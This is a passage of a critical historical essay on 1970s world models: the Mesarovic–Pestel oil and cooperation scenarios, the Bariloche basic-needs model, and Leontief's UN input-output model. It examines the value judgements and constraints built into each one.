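Surprisingly, the importers produce less when oil stays cheap than they do at the optimal price. If oil stays at $1.35 a barrel in 1963 dollars, the price of the early 1960s, the world uses it up early in the twenty-first century without having developed substitutes. The rich market economies then produce only $5.5 trillion in 2025, against almost $8 trillion with the optimal price. The developing regions outside the Middle East and China produce less than $2 trillion, against more than $4 trillion.

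This is a good argument against very cheap oil, but it doesn't show that the exporters' best price was also best for importers, who might have done better at an intermediate price. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, prices above the optimum left every region worse off. That result doesn't cover prices below the optimum.

The comparison also counts only output in 2025 and gives no weight to earlier years. This omission is serious for poor importers, since higher regional output in 2025 does not help someone who went hungry in 1975 because fertiliser was scarce. Mesarovic and Pestel themselves reported that the oil shortage had already cut South Asia's fertiliser production by hundreds of thousands of tonnes in 1973, and that developing countries would spend more than five times as much on imported oil in 1974 as in 1970.

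A second set of runs deals with conflict. In the first run, the Middle East limits its production to 14 billion barrels a year. In the second, the rich countries retaliate by charging more for the machinery they export. In the third, both sides refrain from these measures, and the Middle East reinvests all its surplus oil income in the rich countries.

| Run | Rich market economies' output in 2025 | Middle East's output in 2025 |
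|---|---|---|
| Middle East limits production | $7 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Rich countries retaliate | over $8 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Cooperation | $8.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

Mesarovic and Pestel concluded that cooperation is better for everybody and called it "scientifically justifiable". The table supports this for the Middle East, which also acquires far more wealth abroad when both sides cooperate. But the rich countries do about as well by retaliating. A rich government that cared only about its own output would have almost no reason to cooperate, unless it feared consequences of conflict that the model leaves out. Otherwise, it would have to care about the Middle East as well.

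### Organic growth

Mesarovic and Pestel's remedy for all these problems was "organic growth", in which cells specialise into organs and each organ grows only as much as the body needs. In undifferentiated growth, cells keep dividing without specialising, as in a tumour. A growing body follows a master plan in its genes. The world has no such plan, and they wanted people to choose one together, with limits on rich countries' use of finite resources and growth where people lack necessities.

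No run of the model produced this remedy, though the runs support parts of it, such as early aid and a gradual rise in the oil price. The comparison with a body adds a value judgement, since an organ cannot choose a different role. Mesarovic and Pestel wrote that historical evolution has assigned a role to each part of an organic system, and a country whose assigned role was to export copper or tea might object to that idea. They did insist on preserving regional diversity, and they granted that the comparison was only an analogy.

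The master plan also fits awkwardly with Mesarovic and Pestel's view that nobody can measure growth and development on a single scale for the whole world, and that each region needs its own path. Because they held this view, the model has no objective function for the world, and goals have to come from the regions. But the plan has to settle conflicts between regional goals, as when the United States wants cheap food and South Asia wants American grain. They answered that interdependence leaves no choice and that every nation must accept limits to its independence. That may well be right, but it is a political position that the isolationist user would reject.

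### Whether letting the user choose makes the tool neutral

At a conference near Vienna a few months before the report came out, Mesarovic and Pestel (1974), in *Multilevel Computer Model of World Development System*, explained why they saw their program as a planning tool and not a predictor. The model is "open", meaning that it cannot run until somebody fills in the missing inputs. In the interactive mode, the user enters these one period at a time and sees each result before deciding on the next step. The user supplies the judgements and values, and the computer does the logic and arithmetic. On this account, the value judgements belong to the user, who can see and change them.

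This defence is partly convincing. An official who thinks the modellers were too pessimistic about the savings rate in Latin America can enter a higher one and see what follows, which a reader of *The Limits to Growth* could not do. Interactive use also makes it harder to mistake a run for a prophecy, and it lets people see and debate political choices that would otherwise be hidden in an equation.

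Letting the user choose a scenario doesn't make the tool neutral, because the modellers decide what the user can choose. They selected which inputs the user can set and, as they said at the conference, the range allowed for each. They also wrote the equations of the lower levels, which the user does not control, and decided to report results as regional totals. No scenario can show what land reform would do for the poorest tenth of Indians, because the model does not divide a region's income among its people. The user also decides how the other regions will behave, so an American official may be setting the Middle East's goals.

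In a note comparing their results with those of the World3 team, Mesarovic and Pestel wrote that conclusions about the future depend on the view of the world built into a model's structure. Yet they also presented their own study as resting on scientific method and real data, not on ideology, and these two statements can't both be the whole truth.

Leaving politics to the user has another drawback. Guetzkow (1987), in *Development and Utilization of Global/World Models in International Affairs*, cites global modellers' agreement that social and political forces matter most for the future and that models represent them least well. Mesarovic and Pestel put these forces in the scenarios, which left the most important part of the forecast to whoever was using the program. The many readers who knew the model only through the book made no choices and saw only the runs that Mesarovic and Pestel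 had selected.

### From the Club of Rome to the Joint Chiefs of Staff

The model attracted users with very different aims. Mesarovic's team in Cleveland demonstrated it by satellite telephone to prime ministers and other officials in at least 18 countries. *Mankind at the Turning Point*, a European Parliament briefing note on the report, mentions a plan for some members to learn the report's methods from its authors in Hannover in February 1975. In March 1975, a military bulletin published a Spanish colonel's translation of *El informe Pestel-Mesarovic* (1974), an account of the report from the French magazine L'Express.

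*Major Global Modeling Studies* describes a special version of the model that former members of the team built for the United States Department of Defense. The planning staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, used it to prepare long-range strategy. Its scenarios were four "future worlds". One continued current trends, with two superpowers in a muted rivalry. In two others the superpowers dominated, in conflict in one and in cooperation in the other. In the fourth they had to share power with other groups of countries, and there were possible conflicts between North and South, such as an oil embargo.

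The Club of Rome saw a conflict over oil as a mistake that the runs would persuade governments to avoid, while the Joint Chiefs saw it as a contingency to prepare for. The same kind of equations could serve both purposes, which is evidence for Mesarovic and Pestel's claim that the program did not dictate anyone's goals. It is also evidence that much of the message came from the scenarios, since none of the four worlds was one of organic growth.

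The equations also changed. The military version had 12 regions, with plans for 14, and a new submodel of labour skills that covered only the United States and the Soviet Union. Parker and Winsberg describe this process, in which a sponsor's priorities determine which parts of a model become more accurate. The added detail would not have helped a later user who wanted to study jobs in Bangladesh.

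## The Bariloche model: maximizing life expectancy

Mesarovic and Pestel left the choice of goals to whoever ran their program, but the team at the Fundación Bariloche chose the goal of meeting everybody's basic needs. They built a model to find out whether each region could do this mostly from its own resources. *Catastrophe or New Society?* (Herrera, Scolnik et al., 1976) describes the model as "quite explicitly normative".

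### The Rio meeting

The idea came from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro, sponsored by the Club of Rome and a Brazilian research institute, at which the MIT group presented early results from World3. The mostly Latin American audience reacted badly. Two thirds of humanity already lived with hunger, bad housing and early death, so a forecast that put the catastrophe in the next century looked to them like a rich country's view of the world. They also thought a policy of global equilibrium would make existing inequality permanent.

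The team's own accounts date the meeting to 1970. *Los límites del desarrollo rebatidos desde el Sur* (Grondona 2020), a history based on the papers of the foundation's president, the physicist Carlos Mallmann, cites a 1971 document that dates the presentation to 1971. The later date fits better because the MIT project began only in the summer of 1970.

The Latin Americans at the meeting asked the foundation to build a different model. Amílcar Herrera, a geologist, directed the work, with the mathematician Hugo Scolnik as his deputy. The Club of Rome funded a feasibility study, and Canada's International Development Research Centre then paid for the work itself.

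Herrera thought that modellers who project present trends take a political position, because they assume that present institutions and values will continue. In his preface to Bruckmann's *Latin American World Model* (1976), the proceedings of a 1974 conference near Vienna, he called the usual distinction between projective and normative models "essentially fallacious". He was right that somebody has to choose what stays constant. But a modeller can project a trend in order to warn against it, as the World3 team did, and later events can prove a projection wrong but not a goal.

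In the society the team wanted, people would produce for need, not profit, and everyone would have a right to food, housing, health care and education. The people who used the land and factories would decide together how to run them, and neither private owners nor the state would own them. Nobody would impose birth control. The economies of rich countries would grow more slowly.

To show that such a society was possible, the team first argued, outside the model, that minerals, energy and pollution set no absolute limits for the foreseeable future. It then used the model to test whether each region had enough capital, labour and farmland.

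### How the model allocates capital and labour

The model has four regions: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each has five production sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods such as machinery, and all other goods and services, including health care. The runs start in 1960, and from 1980 every region follows the new policies. For each year after that, the program solves a problem that looks like this in simplified form:

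choose the capital Ki and labour Li for each sector i so as to maximize

E = f(food, houses, schooling, urbanisation, jobs in industry and farming)

subject to

Yi = Ai × Ki^a × Li^(1−a)

K1 + … + K5 = K and L1 + … + L5 = L

next year's K = K + output of capital goods − wear and tear

E is life expectancy at birth, Yi is the output of a sector, and Ai is its productivity, which rises by a fixed percentage every year. K and L are the region's total capital and labour. The formula for Yi is a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. The team chose this function because poor regions have many workers and few machines, and need to be able to use one in place of the other.

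The program also calculates population. Herrera and his team compared countries and found that a few living conditions, such as calories, houses per family and school enrolment, predicted life expectancy very well (a correlation of 0.95) and birth rates nearly as well (0.90). Better living conditions therefore lengthen lives and reduce births in the model. Herrera and colleagues warned that these were correlations, not causes, but the program treats them as causes, since it builds schools and houses for the extra years of life the equation predicts. If, for example, people in countries with many schools live longer mainly because those countries are richer in other ways, the program builds too many schools.

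### Why life expectancy

The team considered three candidates for the objective function. It rejected gross national product (GNP), the usual choice, because growth in most poor countries did not go towards the basic needs of the majority. Maximizing the satisfaction of basic needs was closer to the team's aims, but someone would have to decide how many houses are worth as much as a school place. Life expectancy provides a common measure, so the program moves capital and workers into food for as long as they add more to life expectancy there than they would in housing or education. The choice also reflects the team's view that a life as long as biology allows is a right that no society can ignore.

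Life expectancy is an attractive objective because making rich people richer can raise a country's GNP but does little to lengthen the average life. However, the objective counts freedom and participation, which the team put at the centre of its new society, only if they lengthen life. It also stops giving guidance once people live long. In the developed region, life expectancy rises by only about three months between 1980 and 2060, while income per person more than triples.

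A more serious defect appears in the run for Asia, where food production eventually fails. Calories fall below what people need to survive, yet calculated life expectancy stays above 65 years because good schools and houses offset the missing food in the equation. The program was maximizing life expectancy as calculated by this equation, and the team had set no minimum for food. The team recognised the problem and stopped the run in 2040.

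### What the constraints decided

Herrera's team would have preferred a program that found the quickest route to the goal over the whole period, but computers of the time were too slow. The program instead maximizes life expectancy one year at a time. A new machine does little for anybody's health in the year it is built, so a program of this kind has little reason to invest for the future. To correct for this, and to keep the results realistic, the team added constraints:

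- Investment may take at most 25% of output.
- Other goods and services must take at least 45% of output, and may not exceed their 1970 share until the region has met its basic needs.
- No basic need may be less well satisfied than in the year before.
- No more than 2% of a sector's workers may move to another sector in one year.
- Once income in the developed region passes $4,500 per person, its economy may grow by only 1 to 2% a year. Poorer regions that have met their needs must raise income per person by at least 2% a year.

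When the constraints conflict, the program drops some of them in a fixed order of priority.

The first two constraints affect the allocation of output more than the objective function does. In Africa in 2000, investment takes 25% of output and other goods and services take 45.4%, so maximizing life expectancy determines only how the remaining 30% is divided between food, housing and education. In all three poor regions, investment rises to the 25% limit and stays there until 2060.

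How much people should give up now for the sake of people later is one of the main value judgements in any long-run model. In the Bariloche model, this judgement is built into the cap on investment. Herrera and his colleagues justified the figure by "historical experience" and "social factors" in a list of technical assumptions, and they reported no run with a different cap. Suppose that three dollars of capital produce a dollar of output a year. Raising investment from 25 to 30% of output would then add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth at first, and take 5% of output away from people living in the 1980s. The change would probably let regions reach their goals sooner without altering the team's political advice, but the level of the cap is still a choice between generations.

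### The runs

The goals were 3,000 calories and 100 grams of protein per person per day, 12 years of schooling, and one house per family, with cheaper houses at first in Africa and Asia.

| Run | Latin America meets its needs | Africa meets its needs | Asia meets its needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 1992 | 2008 | Never |
| Asian harvests 50% larger per hectare | as above | as above | 2020 |
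| Rich countries give 2% of GNP in aid | receives no aid | 2008, but with housing sooner | Housing about 15 years sooner |
| Technical progress ends by 2000 | Later | Never | Never |
| Present inequality continues | 2043 | 2046 | not stated |

The developed countries meet their needs within a few years of the start in every run. Latin America meets its needs with an income of only $809 per person (in 1960 dollars) and Africa with $559, at growth rates that were normal at the time.

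Asia fails in the standard run because it runs out of farmland in 2010. Food gets more expensive to produce and takes money from housing and education, so the birth rate stays high and there are more people to feed. Calories per person begin to fall in the 2020s, and by 2040 the region has nearly eight billion people. When the team raised the assumed Asian harvest from four to six tonnes per hectare, still well below the theoretical maximum, the region met all its needs by 2020 but would run short of food some years after 2060.

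In the aid run, transfers to Africa and Asia rise from 0.2% of the rich countries' GNP in 1980 to 2% in 1990. They raise African income per person in 2000 by 42%, but hardly change when Africans have enough food and schooling, because the standard run already brought both close to the target. The team concluded that aid is not decisive. Mesarovic and Pestel had found aid essential, but their target was a smaller income gap between rich and poor regions, and a 42% gain counts for much more by that measure.

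Oddly, the donors also end up richer in the aid run. By 2060 their income is $14,250 per person, half as much again as without aid. The aid drains their capital, and the program responds by investing more and letting them grow faster within the permitted 1 to 2%. The team acknowledged this and pointed out that the cap on growth was a political decision, not the fastest the rich economies could grow.

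In the run without technical progress, productivity growth starts to slow in 1980 and stops in 2000. This has little effect on basic needs in the developed countries. Latin America still meets its needs, but its income in 2060 is $1,173 per person instead of $5,746. Africa reaches the food target only briefly, schooling never reaches more than 70% of children, and income per person falls from about 2006 as population outgrows production. Asia collapses in much the same way. Changing this one assumption makes the Bariloche model, which was built to refute World3, produce a collapse like World3's in two of its four regions.

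### Equality or growth

The team's strongest political claim is that redistribution is the only practical way to meet basic needs soon. The calculation behind it is simple. The team counted needs as met when the poorest fifth of the population could afford them. If a region would need an income of B dollars per person when everybody has the same, and the poorest fifth receive a share s of all income, the region needs an average income of

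C = B × 0.20 / s

In the richer part of South America, B was $807 and the poorest fifth received 4% of income, so average income had to reach $4,035, five times as much. In most poor regions the factor was between three and five. Herrera's team then found when incomes in the standard run reach these higher levels, which gave a delay of about 50 years in Latin America and 38 in Africa. To meet the needs by about 2000 without redistribution, the poor regions' economies would have to grow by 10 to 12% a year.

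The dates favor the unequal society, because they assume the growth rate from a run in which people invest heavily and do without inessential goods. The team judged growth of 10 to 12% a year impossible. That was reasonable for all the poor regions at once but too strong for a single country, since the team's own table shows Japan growing by 10.6% a year in the 1960s.

The calculation compares only complete equality with no change. If the poorest fifth of South Americans received 8% of income instead of 4%, the factor would drop from 5 to 2.5. Latin America would then reach the necessary income of about $2,000 before 2020, some 25 years sooner than with unchanged shares. A reforming government might carry out such a partial redistribution, and it would remove about half the delay. The calculation therefore supports redistribution, but not the claim that only a new society would be enough.

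Full equality in the model also means equality between countries, because the program treats each region as a single economy. The team said this "presupposes total collaboration" among a region's countries. The Asian region includes Saudi Arabia, Iran and Iraq as well as India and Bangladesh, so averaging incomes there amounts to sharing the Gulf's oil revenues with Bengal. Africa includes Libya and South Africa as well as Mali. The equations also assume that people work and invest just as much after a complete redistribution as before it. Economists disagree about how much redistribution affects work and investment.

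### Assumptions presented as technical

Herrera and colleagues stated their most important assumptions openly. They described several as cautious technical estimates, though a critic could reasonably see those assumptions as favouring the result.

Technical progress is the clearest case. In the model, productivity rises by 1% a year in food and housing, 1.5% in capital goods and 0.5% in education. *Major Global Modeling Studies* points out that no region has to spend anything on research to achieve this. The team called the rates conservative because they were lower than those of the past, which is correct for capital goods and consumer goods. But the team's own estimates for 1960 to 1970 put productivity growth in food at only 0.5% a year in Latin America, 0.84% in Asia and 0.91% in Africa, and in housing at 0.5% everywhere. Over 40 years, annual growth of 1% instead of 0.5% gives 22% more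 housing from the same workers and capital, and housing is the need that Asia takes longest to meet.

The team left natural resources out of the equations and assumed that raw materials and energy would cost about the same until 2060. It argued that minerals and fuels made up only 2 to 3% of GNP, so even a 50% rise in their cost would take no more than another 1.5% of GNP. Herrera added that using a metal does not destroy it. That doesn't apply to oil or coal, which can be burned only once. On climate, the team cited a study that found the northern hemisphere had cooled by 0.6 °C between 1958 and 1969, and concluded that natural processes had so far more than offset the heat released by human activity.

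It was uncertain whether resources would stay cheap, so the team took an inductive risk when it judged the evidence good enough to leave them out of the model. In the introduction, the team promises to show "beyond all reasonable doubt" that there are no absolute limits, but in a later chapter it concedes a "minimal" degree of risk.

Foreign trade is another weak point. Every region's trade deficit disappears within 20 years of 1980 because the team assumed that it would. Nothing in the program ensures that one region's exports match the others' imports.

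Some of the team's conclusions also go beyond the runs, and *Major Global Modeling Studies* lists several. The team claimed, for instance, that better living conditions can bring population growth to a halt, but only the developed region's population stops growing. Even with the higher Asian yields, the published figures imply that world population is still growing by about 0.5% a year in 2060. *Major Global Modeling Studies* also objects that Asia meets its needs only with an effective population policy and considerable aid. This objection is too harsh, because Asia needs neither in the run with better harvests.

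The conclusion about Asian farmland is more misleading. The team wrote that the shortage would be felt only after 80 years, which gives Asia enough time to solve the problem, for example by raising crop yields. This counts higher yields twice, because the 80 years come from the run in which yields have already risen by half. In the standard run, all the land is in use 30 years after 1980, and food per person declines soon afterwards.

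The conclusions also state that under present conditions aid would mostly increase the spending of privileged groups in poor countries. That may be true, but no run combined aid with inequality. The aid run assumes equal distribution, and the calculation about inequality includes no aid.

### The case for declared values

The fullest defence of the model comes from a group that Scolnik led in Rio de Janeiro, in answers to a questionnaire that Meadows and colleagues sent to global modellers. Scolnik was the only one of the group who had worked on the original model. The group argued that no model is neutral, because values guide which variables modellers choose and how they link them. It concluded that modellers should state as many of their values as possible, because readers can criticise stated values more easily than implicit ones.

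This argument is convincing up to a point, and the Bariloche report supports it. A reader who objects to equality knows which assumption to change, and the team published the result of changing it, but the report gives no such help to a reader who thinks the investment cap is too low. Declaring the main values may even make the others harder to notice, because a team so frank about its politics seems unlikely to have hidden anything in its technical tables.

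Scolnik's group also defended the use of optimization. If a modeller tries several policies in an ordinary simulation and none reaches the goal, nobody can tell whether the goal is impossible or the modeller has missed the right policy. An optimizing program searches for the right policy. This is the best reason for the team's method, and it works well when the program succeeds, since one feasible path shows that a goal is attainable. But a program that looks only one year ahead can miss a path that requires early sacrifices, so Asia's failure in the standard run doesn't prove that Asia could not have succeeded with the lower yields.

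The group said that the model reproduced the years 1960 to 1970 with errors below 5% in every case, but the table in *Catastrophe or New Society?* shows larger errors. The calculated birth rate in Latin America and income per person in Africa are both about 9% too low, and the death rate in the developed countries is 15% too high. These errors are not large for a model of this kind, and the group said that a good fit to the past proves little about the future.

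The group also listed the amount of arable land, the maximum yield and the rates of technical progress as matters of subjective judgement. It admitted that it had done only partial sensitivity tests, because each change meant recalibrating the whole model, which took too much computer time. Nobody tested the Bariloche model the way Scolnik had tested World3. He had used optimization to search for World3's weak points, and found that changes of less than 5% in some poorly known constants let the population grow until 2300.

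The group itself stated the most serious difficulty, which is that a single objective function assumes a whole society can agree on its goals. The group believed that governments represent class interests, and it thought it more realistic to model several actors with conflicting aims. The runs show what a united region could achieve. The original team had deliberately left aside the question of how a divided region might become united, because it believed that nobody can predict how societies change.

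### Basic needs after Bariloche

The model had its greatest influence through the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency. Scolnik and Michael Hopkins prepared a 15-region version for the ILO's World Employment Conference in Geneva in 1976. The conference formally adopted basic needs as a major target of development. The smaller regions removed some of the hidden sharing between countries, since the oil producers of the Middle East were no longer in the same region as India.

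In March of the same year, the armed forces seized power in Argentina. The new government ended the state subsidy that had paid for much of the foundation's work, and many foundation members went into exile, according to Grondona. Scolnik's group continued working on the model at a university in Rio de Janeiro until 1979. By the summer of 1980 no team was maintaining it.

The phrase "basic needs" outlasted the model, but its meaning changed. The Bariloche team used it for what an egalitarian society owes to everybody. In the 1980s, Latin American statistical offices measured poverty by unmet basic needs, counting the households that fell below a minimum. Argentina's office published such a count in 1984, based on the 1980 census. Grondona argues that the later documents credited the ILO and other international bodies, so that Latin Americans received an idea from their own region as if it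 had come from the North. She returned to the subject in English in *Latin American World Model* (2025), which presents the model as a "Third World" voice in the debate over limits and follows its "spectral presence" in present-day discussion.

The original book is also back in print in a new Spanish edition, *¿Catastrofe o nueva sociedad?* by Herrera, Scolnick and colleagues, with a historical introduction by three of its authors. Mallmann had noticed the change of meaning by 1978, when he and two co-authors warned that the fashionable phrase "satisfaction of basic needs" was dangerous because it was narrower than their own comprehensive idea of human needs.

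## Leontief's United Nations model: halving the income gap

While the Bariloche team asked whether poor countries could give everybody enough, the United Nations wanted to narrow the gap in average income between rich and poor countries. Its General Assembly adopted an International Development Strategy in 1970, and UN agencies later added more targets. By 2000, developing countries were to create a billion jobs and account for a quarter of the world's manufacturing. Their food production was to grow by at least 4% a year. The ratio of average income in rich countries to that in poor ones was to fall from 12 to about 7. Delegates had agreed on these figures, but nobody had checked whether the world economy could meet all of them together.

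The UN's long-range planning office asked Leontief to find out. The Dutch government funded the start of the work because it feared that pollution and dwindling resources would prevent the targets from being met. Leontief received the Nobel Prize in 1973 for inventing input-output analysis, the method behind the model. Anne Carter and Peter Petri built the model at Brandeis University in Massachusetts, and UN officials helped choose the scenarios and prepare the final report. *The future of the world economy* (Leontief, Carter and colleagues, 1977) presented the results.

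### A two-industry example

An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing each industry's purchases by its total output gives a kind of recipe for its product. Here are the recipes for an invented economy with two industries.

| | For one unit of farm goods | For one unit of manufactures |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods needed | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Manufactures needed | 0.4 | 0.1 |

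These four numbers form a matrix, A. Households want 40 units of each product, which economists call final demand, d. Total output, x, has to cover what the industries use up, which is Ax, as well as what households take:

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For this economy, (I − A)⁻¹ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.67, 1.33]], so each industry must produce 80 units. Farms and factories use 40 of the 80 units of farm goods (0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 80) and leave 40 for households. They also use 40 units of manufactures and leave 40 for households.

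If households now want ten more units of farm goods, growing them takes 2 more units of farm goods, such as seed, and 4 of manufactures, such as fertiliser. Producing those inputs takes a further 1.6 units of farm goods and 1.2 of manufactures, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Including the original ten units, the rounds add up to 15 units of farm goods and 6.7 of manufactures, so total output rises to 95 and 86.7.

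The two equations contain four quantities, the two outputs and the two final demands, and someone has to fix two of them before the equations can give the others. So far the example has fixed what households want. Suppose instead that the factories cannot make more than 80 units, and households still want the ten extra units of farm goods. The equations then give a farm output of 92.5 and leave households only 35 units of manufactures. The same recipes that gave a production target for industry when final demand was fixed now give a sacrifice of five units of manufactures, because factory capacity is fixed instead. Leontief (1980), in *The World Economy of the Year 2000*, considered this freedom to choose what to fix the main strength of his method.

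The recipes allow no substitution between inputs. If fertiliser runs short, extra farm workers cannot make up for it. The elasticity of substitution is therefore zero, whereas the Bariloche team had set it at 1 for capital and labour. In *International Trade*, a review of Leontief's work on the subject, Duchin (2000) explains that Leontief thought industries could swap one input for another only within a narrow range, which makes fixed recipes a fair approximation.

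### From two industries to the world

The UN model has 15 regions, each with a table of about 45 sectors, including eight pollutants and five ways of cleaning them up. Each region has 175 equations and 229 variables, so the user has to fix 54 of the variables. The team took population from UN projections, so poverty has no effect on births in the model, although it does in World3 and the Bariloche model.

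Trade in the model is deliberately simple. Regions sell each product into an imaginary world pool and buy from it. Each region supplies a preset share of the world's exports and imports a preset proportion of what it uses. Prices are calculated separately and do not affect what anybody buys or produces.

Input-output tables for most poor countries were missing or hard to compare, so Leontief's team relied mainly on those of rich countries, especially the United States, and estimated how each industry's mix of inputs changes as income per person rises. As a region gets richer in the model, it adopts the methods that rich countries already use. This was partly for convenience, but it also builds in the idea that development means becoming more like the United States.

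The results are snapshots of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Stanislav Menshikov, a senior UN planning official, wrote that the solution for each year was practically independent of the solutions for earlier years. The model can therefore show that a certain world in 2000 would be consistent, for example that its steel and machine industries would produce enough to supply each other, but not that there is a way to reach that world.

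### Which quantity has to adjust

In scenario A, the team assumed full employment in rich countries and balanced foreign payments in poor ones, and calculated how fast each region could grow. In the other main scenarios, it set the growth rates in advance and calculated the investment, imports and foreign debt they would require.

| Scenario | Growth of total output, rich countries | Growth of total output, poor countries | Income ratio in 2000 (12 in 1970) |
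|---|---|---|---|
| A: past trends | 3.9% a year, computed | 5.4% a year, computed | 11.2, or about 12 |
| UN growth targets | 4.5%, fixed | 6.0%, fixed | 12 |
| X | 4.0%, fixed | 7.2%, fixed | 7.7 |
| C | 3.6%, fixed | 6.9%, fixed | 7.2 |

For scenario A, Fontela Montes (2007), in *Leontief and the Future of the World Economy*, gives an income ratio of 11.2, but the growth rates he reports for income per person (3.2% and 3.1%) imply a ratio slightly above 12. Either way, the gap hardly changes. It doesn't change under the UN's growth targets either, because population grows faster in poor countries. Their total output grows faster than that of rich countries, but their income per person grows at the same 3.5%. This finding was useful because it showed that the UN's growth target was incompatible with its income target. A government could meet the growth target every year without getting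 closer to the income target.

In scenarios X and C, the team chose growth rates that would roughly halve the income gap by 2000 and could close it by the middle of the twenty-first century. The halving was therefore an assumption of these scenarios, not a finding.

*Major Global Modeling Studies* reports that the team also tried more generous assumptions about mineral reserves, foreign aid, permitted deficits and farm investment, and that none reduced the income ratio as desired. According to Fontela Montes, growth rates were inputs in runs of this kind. If so, the team had already fixed the income ratio, and more aid or copper could change the deficits and mining costs but not the ratio.

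The fall from 12 to 7.7 is also less than a halving, and it is a fall only in the ratio of incomes. Suppose income per person is 1,200 in the rich region and 100 in the poor one, and both grow at the rates in scenario X (3.3% and 4.9% a year per person). After 30 years the incomes are about 3,180 and 420. The ratio falls to 7.6, but the difference grows from 1,100 to 2,760. Whether inequality has gone down depends on whether one cares about ratios or differences. The UN made that value judgement when it worded its target.

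### The price of catching up

To grow this fast, poor countries have to invest 30 to 40% of their output, whereas the UN strategy recommended a minimum of 20%. If growth were proportional to investment, investing 20% would give growth of less than 5% a year, and the income ratio would rise. Leontief and his colleagues concluded that governments might need drastic measures, including higher taxes and a larger public sector.

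People give up consumption in the meantime, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a country has an income of 100 per person. If it invests 20% and grows by 3.5% a year per person, people consume 80 in the first year. If it invests 35% and grows by 4.9%, they consume 65. Consumption under the ambitious plan catches up after about 15 years and is about a fifth higher after 30, so the plan is good for a child and bad for most old people. A target for 2000 gives no weight to the lean years, and a model that computes three snapshots does not add up the consumption lost in them. The Bariloche model limited investment to 25% of output, so it could not have produced this path.

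Scenario X also leaves poor countries with large foreign debts, because they import far more than they can pay for. By 2000, the group of Latin American countries that includes Brazil, Mexico and Argentina has a yearly payments deficit of $243 billion. Trade accounts for only $85 billion, while interest and other payments on foreign capital come to $173 billion, offset a little by aid and investment from abroad. Most of the deficit therefore comes from assuming that foreigners lend the money. If they gave it instead, the same factories and imports would leave a much smaller deficit. Fontela Montes credits the model with showing early signs of the debt crisis that later hit developing countries.

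The value judgement in scenarios A and X is the choice of what to hold fixed. Scenario A requires foreign payments to balance, so when poor countries cannot earn enough abroad, their people's incomes have to be lower. Scenario X fixes those incomes, so lenders or donors have to cover any shortfall in foreign payments. Neither choice is a mistake. Scenario A probably describes creditors' behaviour better, and by Fontela Montes's reckoning it was closer to what happened by 2000. But calling scenario A realistic and scenario X a wish assumes that the creditors' present rules cannot change.

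The policy conclusion depends heavily on the model's closure, the choice of which variables to fix in advance. If the balance of payments is fixed, the UN should lower its target, but if incomes are fixed, it should press for new rules on trade and aid. The team's report presents both slower growth and changed economic relations between rich and poor countries as options, and favours the second.

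### Disarmament and the new economic order

Leontief kept a version of the model at New York University and in 1980 used it to compare three futures. In one, the "old economic order", poor regions have to balance their payments, and rich regions pass on the same fraction of their income as before 1970. The gap between rich regions and poor ones without mineral wealth is somewhat wider in 2000 than in 1970, and living standards fall in some regions. Leontief reached the same conclusion with high and low population projections, so it does not depend much on the assumed population growth, at least over 30 years.

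Leontief modelled the "new economic order" that developing countries were then demanding at the UN as a halving of the income gap between rich and resource-poor regions by 2000. He fixed the incomes of the resource-poor regions and dropped the equations that made their payments balance, because keeping those equations would have left the model with more equations than unknowns, and no solution. Rich regions and oil exporters lend whatever is needed at 5% interest. By 2000, the resource-poor regions' exports pay for only a quarter of their imports, and rich regions devote 3.1% of their output to the programme, compared with less than 1% in the 1970s. Rich regions produce slightly more than under the old order, to supply the goods, and consume slightly less.

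Leontief wrote that the practical possibility of such a programme "must be seriously questioned". He doubted that voters and governments would accept it. Nothing in the run itself suggests that the programme is impractical, because a rich region that gives up 3.1% of its output still grows richer.

Leontief called a third scenario, based on arms control, "by far the most promising". In it, the United States and the Soviet Union spend a third less on their armed forces in 2000 than under the old order, and all other regions spend 40% less. The rich regions give 15% of their savings as aid in 1990 and 25% in 2000, and keep the rest for their own people. Incomes in the resource-poor regions grow much faster than under the old order, though more slowly than under the new order. The rich regions end up richer than in either of the other scenarios.

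That ranking is Leontief's own, since the model has no objective function. Someone who cared mainly about the poorest regions would rank the new order first. The arms run looks attractive partly because it requires so little of rich countries. If a rich country spends 6% of its income on its armed forces, a one-third cut frees 2%. A quarter of that is 0.5% of income, about a sixth of what the new order requires. Leontief also applied a stricter political test to aid than to disarmament. He doubted that rich countries would lend 3.1% of their output, but raised no similar doubt about whether the two superpowers would agree to cut their forces by a third.

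### Objections and the authors' reply

In *The future of the world economy*, an appraisal with the same title as the UN study, Agarwal, Spinanger and Stecher (1978) of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy in Germany criticised the study's idea of development. They argued that it relied on heavy industry for growth. In their view, such industry needs a lot of capital, employs few people and would find few customers abroad, so it would worsen both unemployment and foreign deficits. They saw too little evidence that poor countries could save or borrow enough to pay for it, and recommended industries that use plenty of labour or local raw materials.

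This objection is strong because the model assumes that poor regions adopt the production methods of rich ones as they grow. A strategy with simpler machinery would need less capital. If it needed a quarter less for each unit of output, an investment share of 35% would drop to about 26%. That is still above the UN's minimum, so countries would have to save much more, but the case for drastic measures would be weaker. The Kiel economists also thought that raising the prices of poor countries' raw materials, one of the changes the UN study supported, would backfire by encouraging rich countries to use less of them.

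Resources for the Future, an American research institute, reviewed the preliminary report, which came out in October 1976. The institute put the developing countries' payments gap at some $190 billion in 1970 prices and attributed its size partly to the fact that prices in the model don't affect trade. In reality, when a country runs out of foreign currency, its own currency usually falls, and it then imports less and exports more. The reviewers had little faith in the specific numbers but found most of the general conclusions reasonable.

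The finding of no physical barrier to growth required food production in poor countries to grow by 4 to 5% a year, a pace that only two or three developed countries had ever sustained for more than a decade or so. In scenario X, low-income Asia more than triples its yields in 30 years while adding only 13% to its farmland. When the team sets growth in advance, it uses the equations to calculate the harvest needed, however large. The team itself judged that farmers could produce that much, and added that this would take social and institutional change. Similarly, the finding that pollution is manageable rests on the cost of cleaning it up, and the model leaves out any damage pollution does to harvests.

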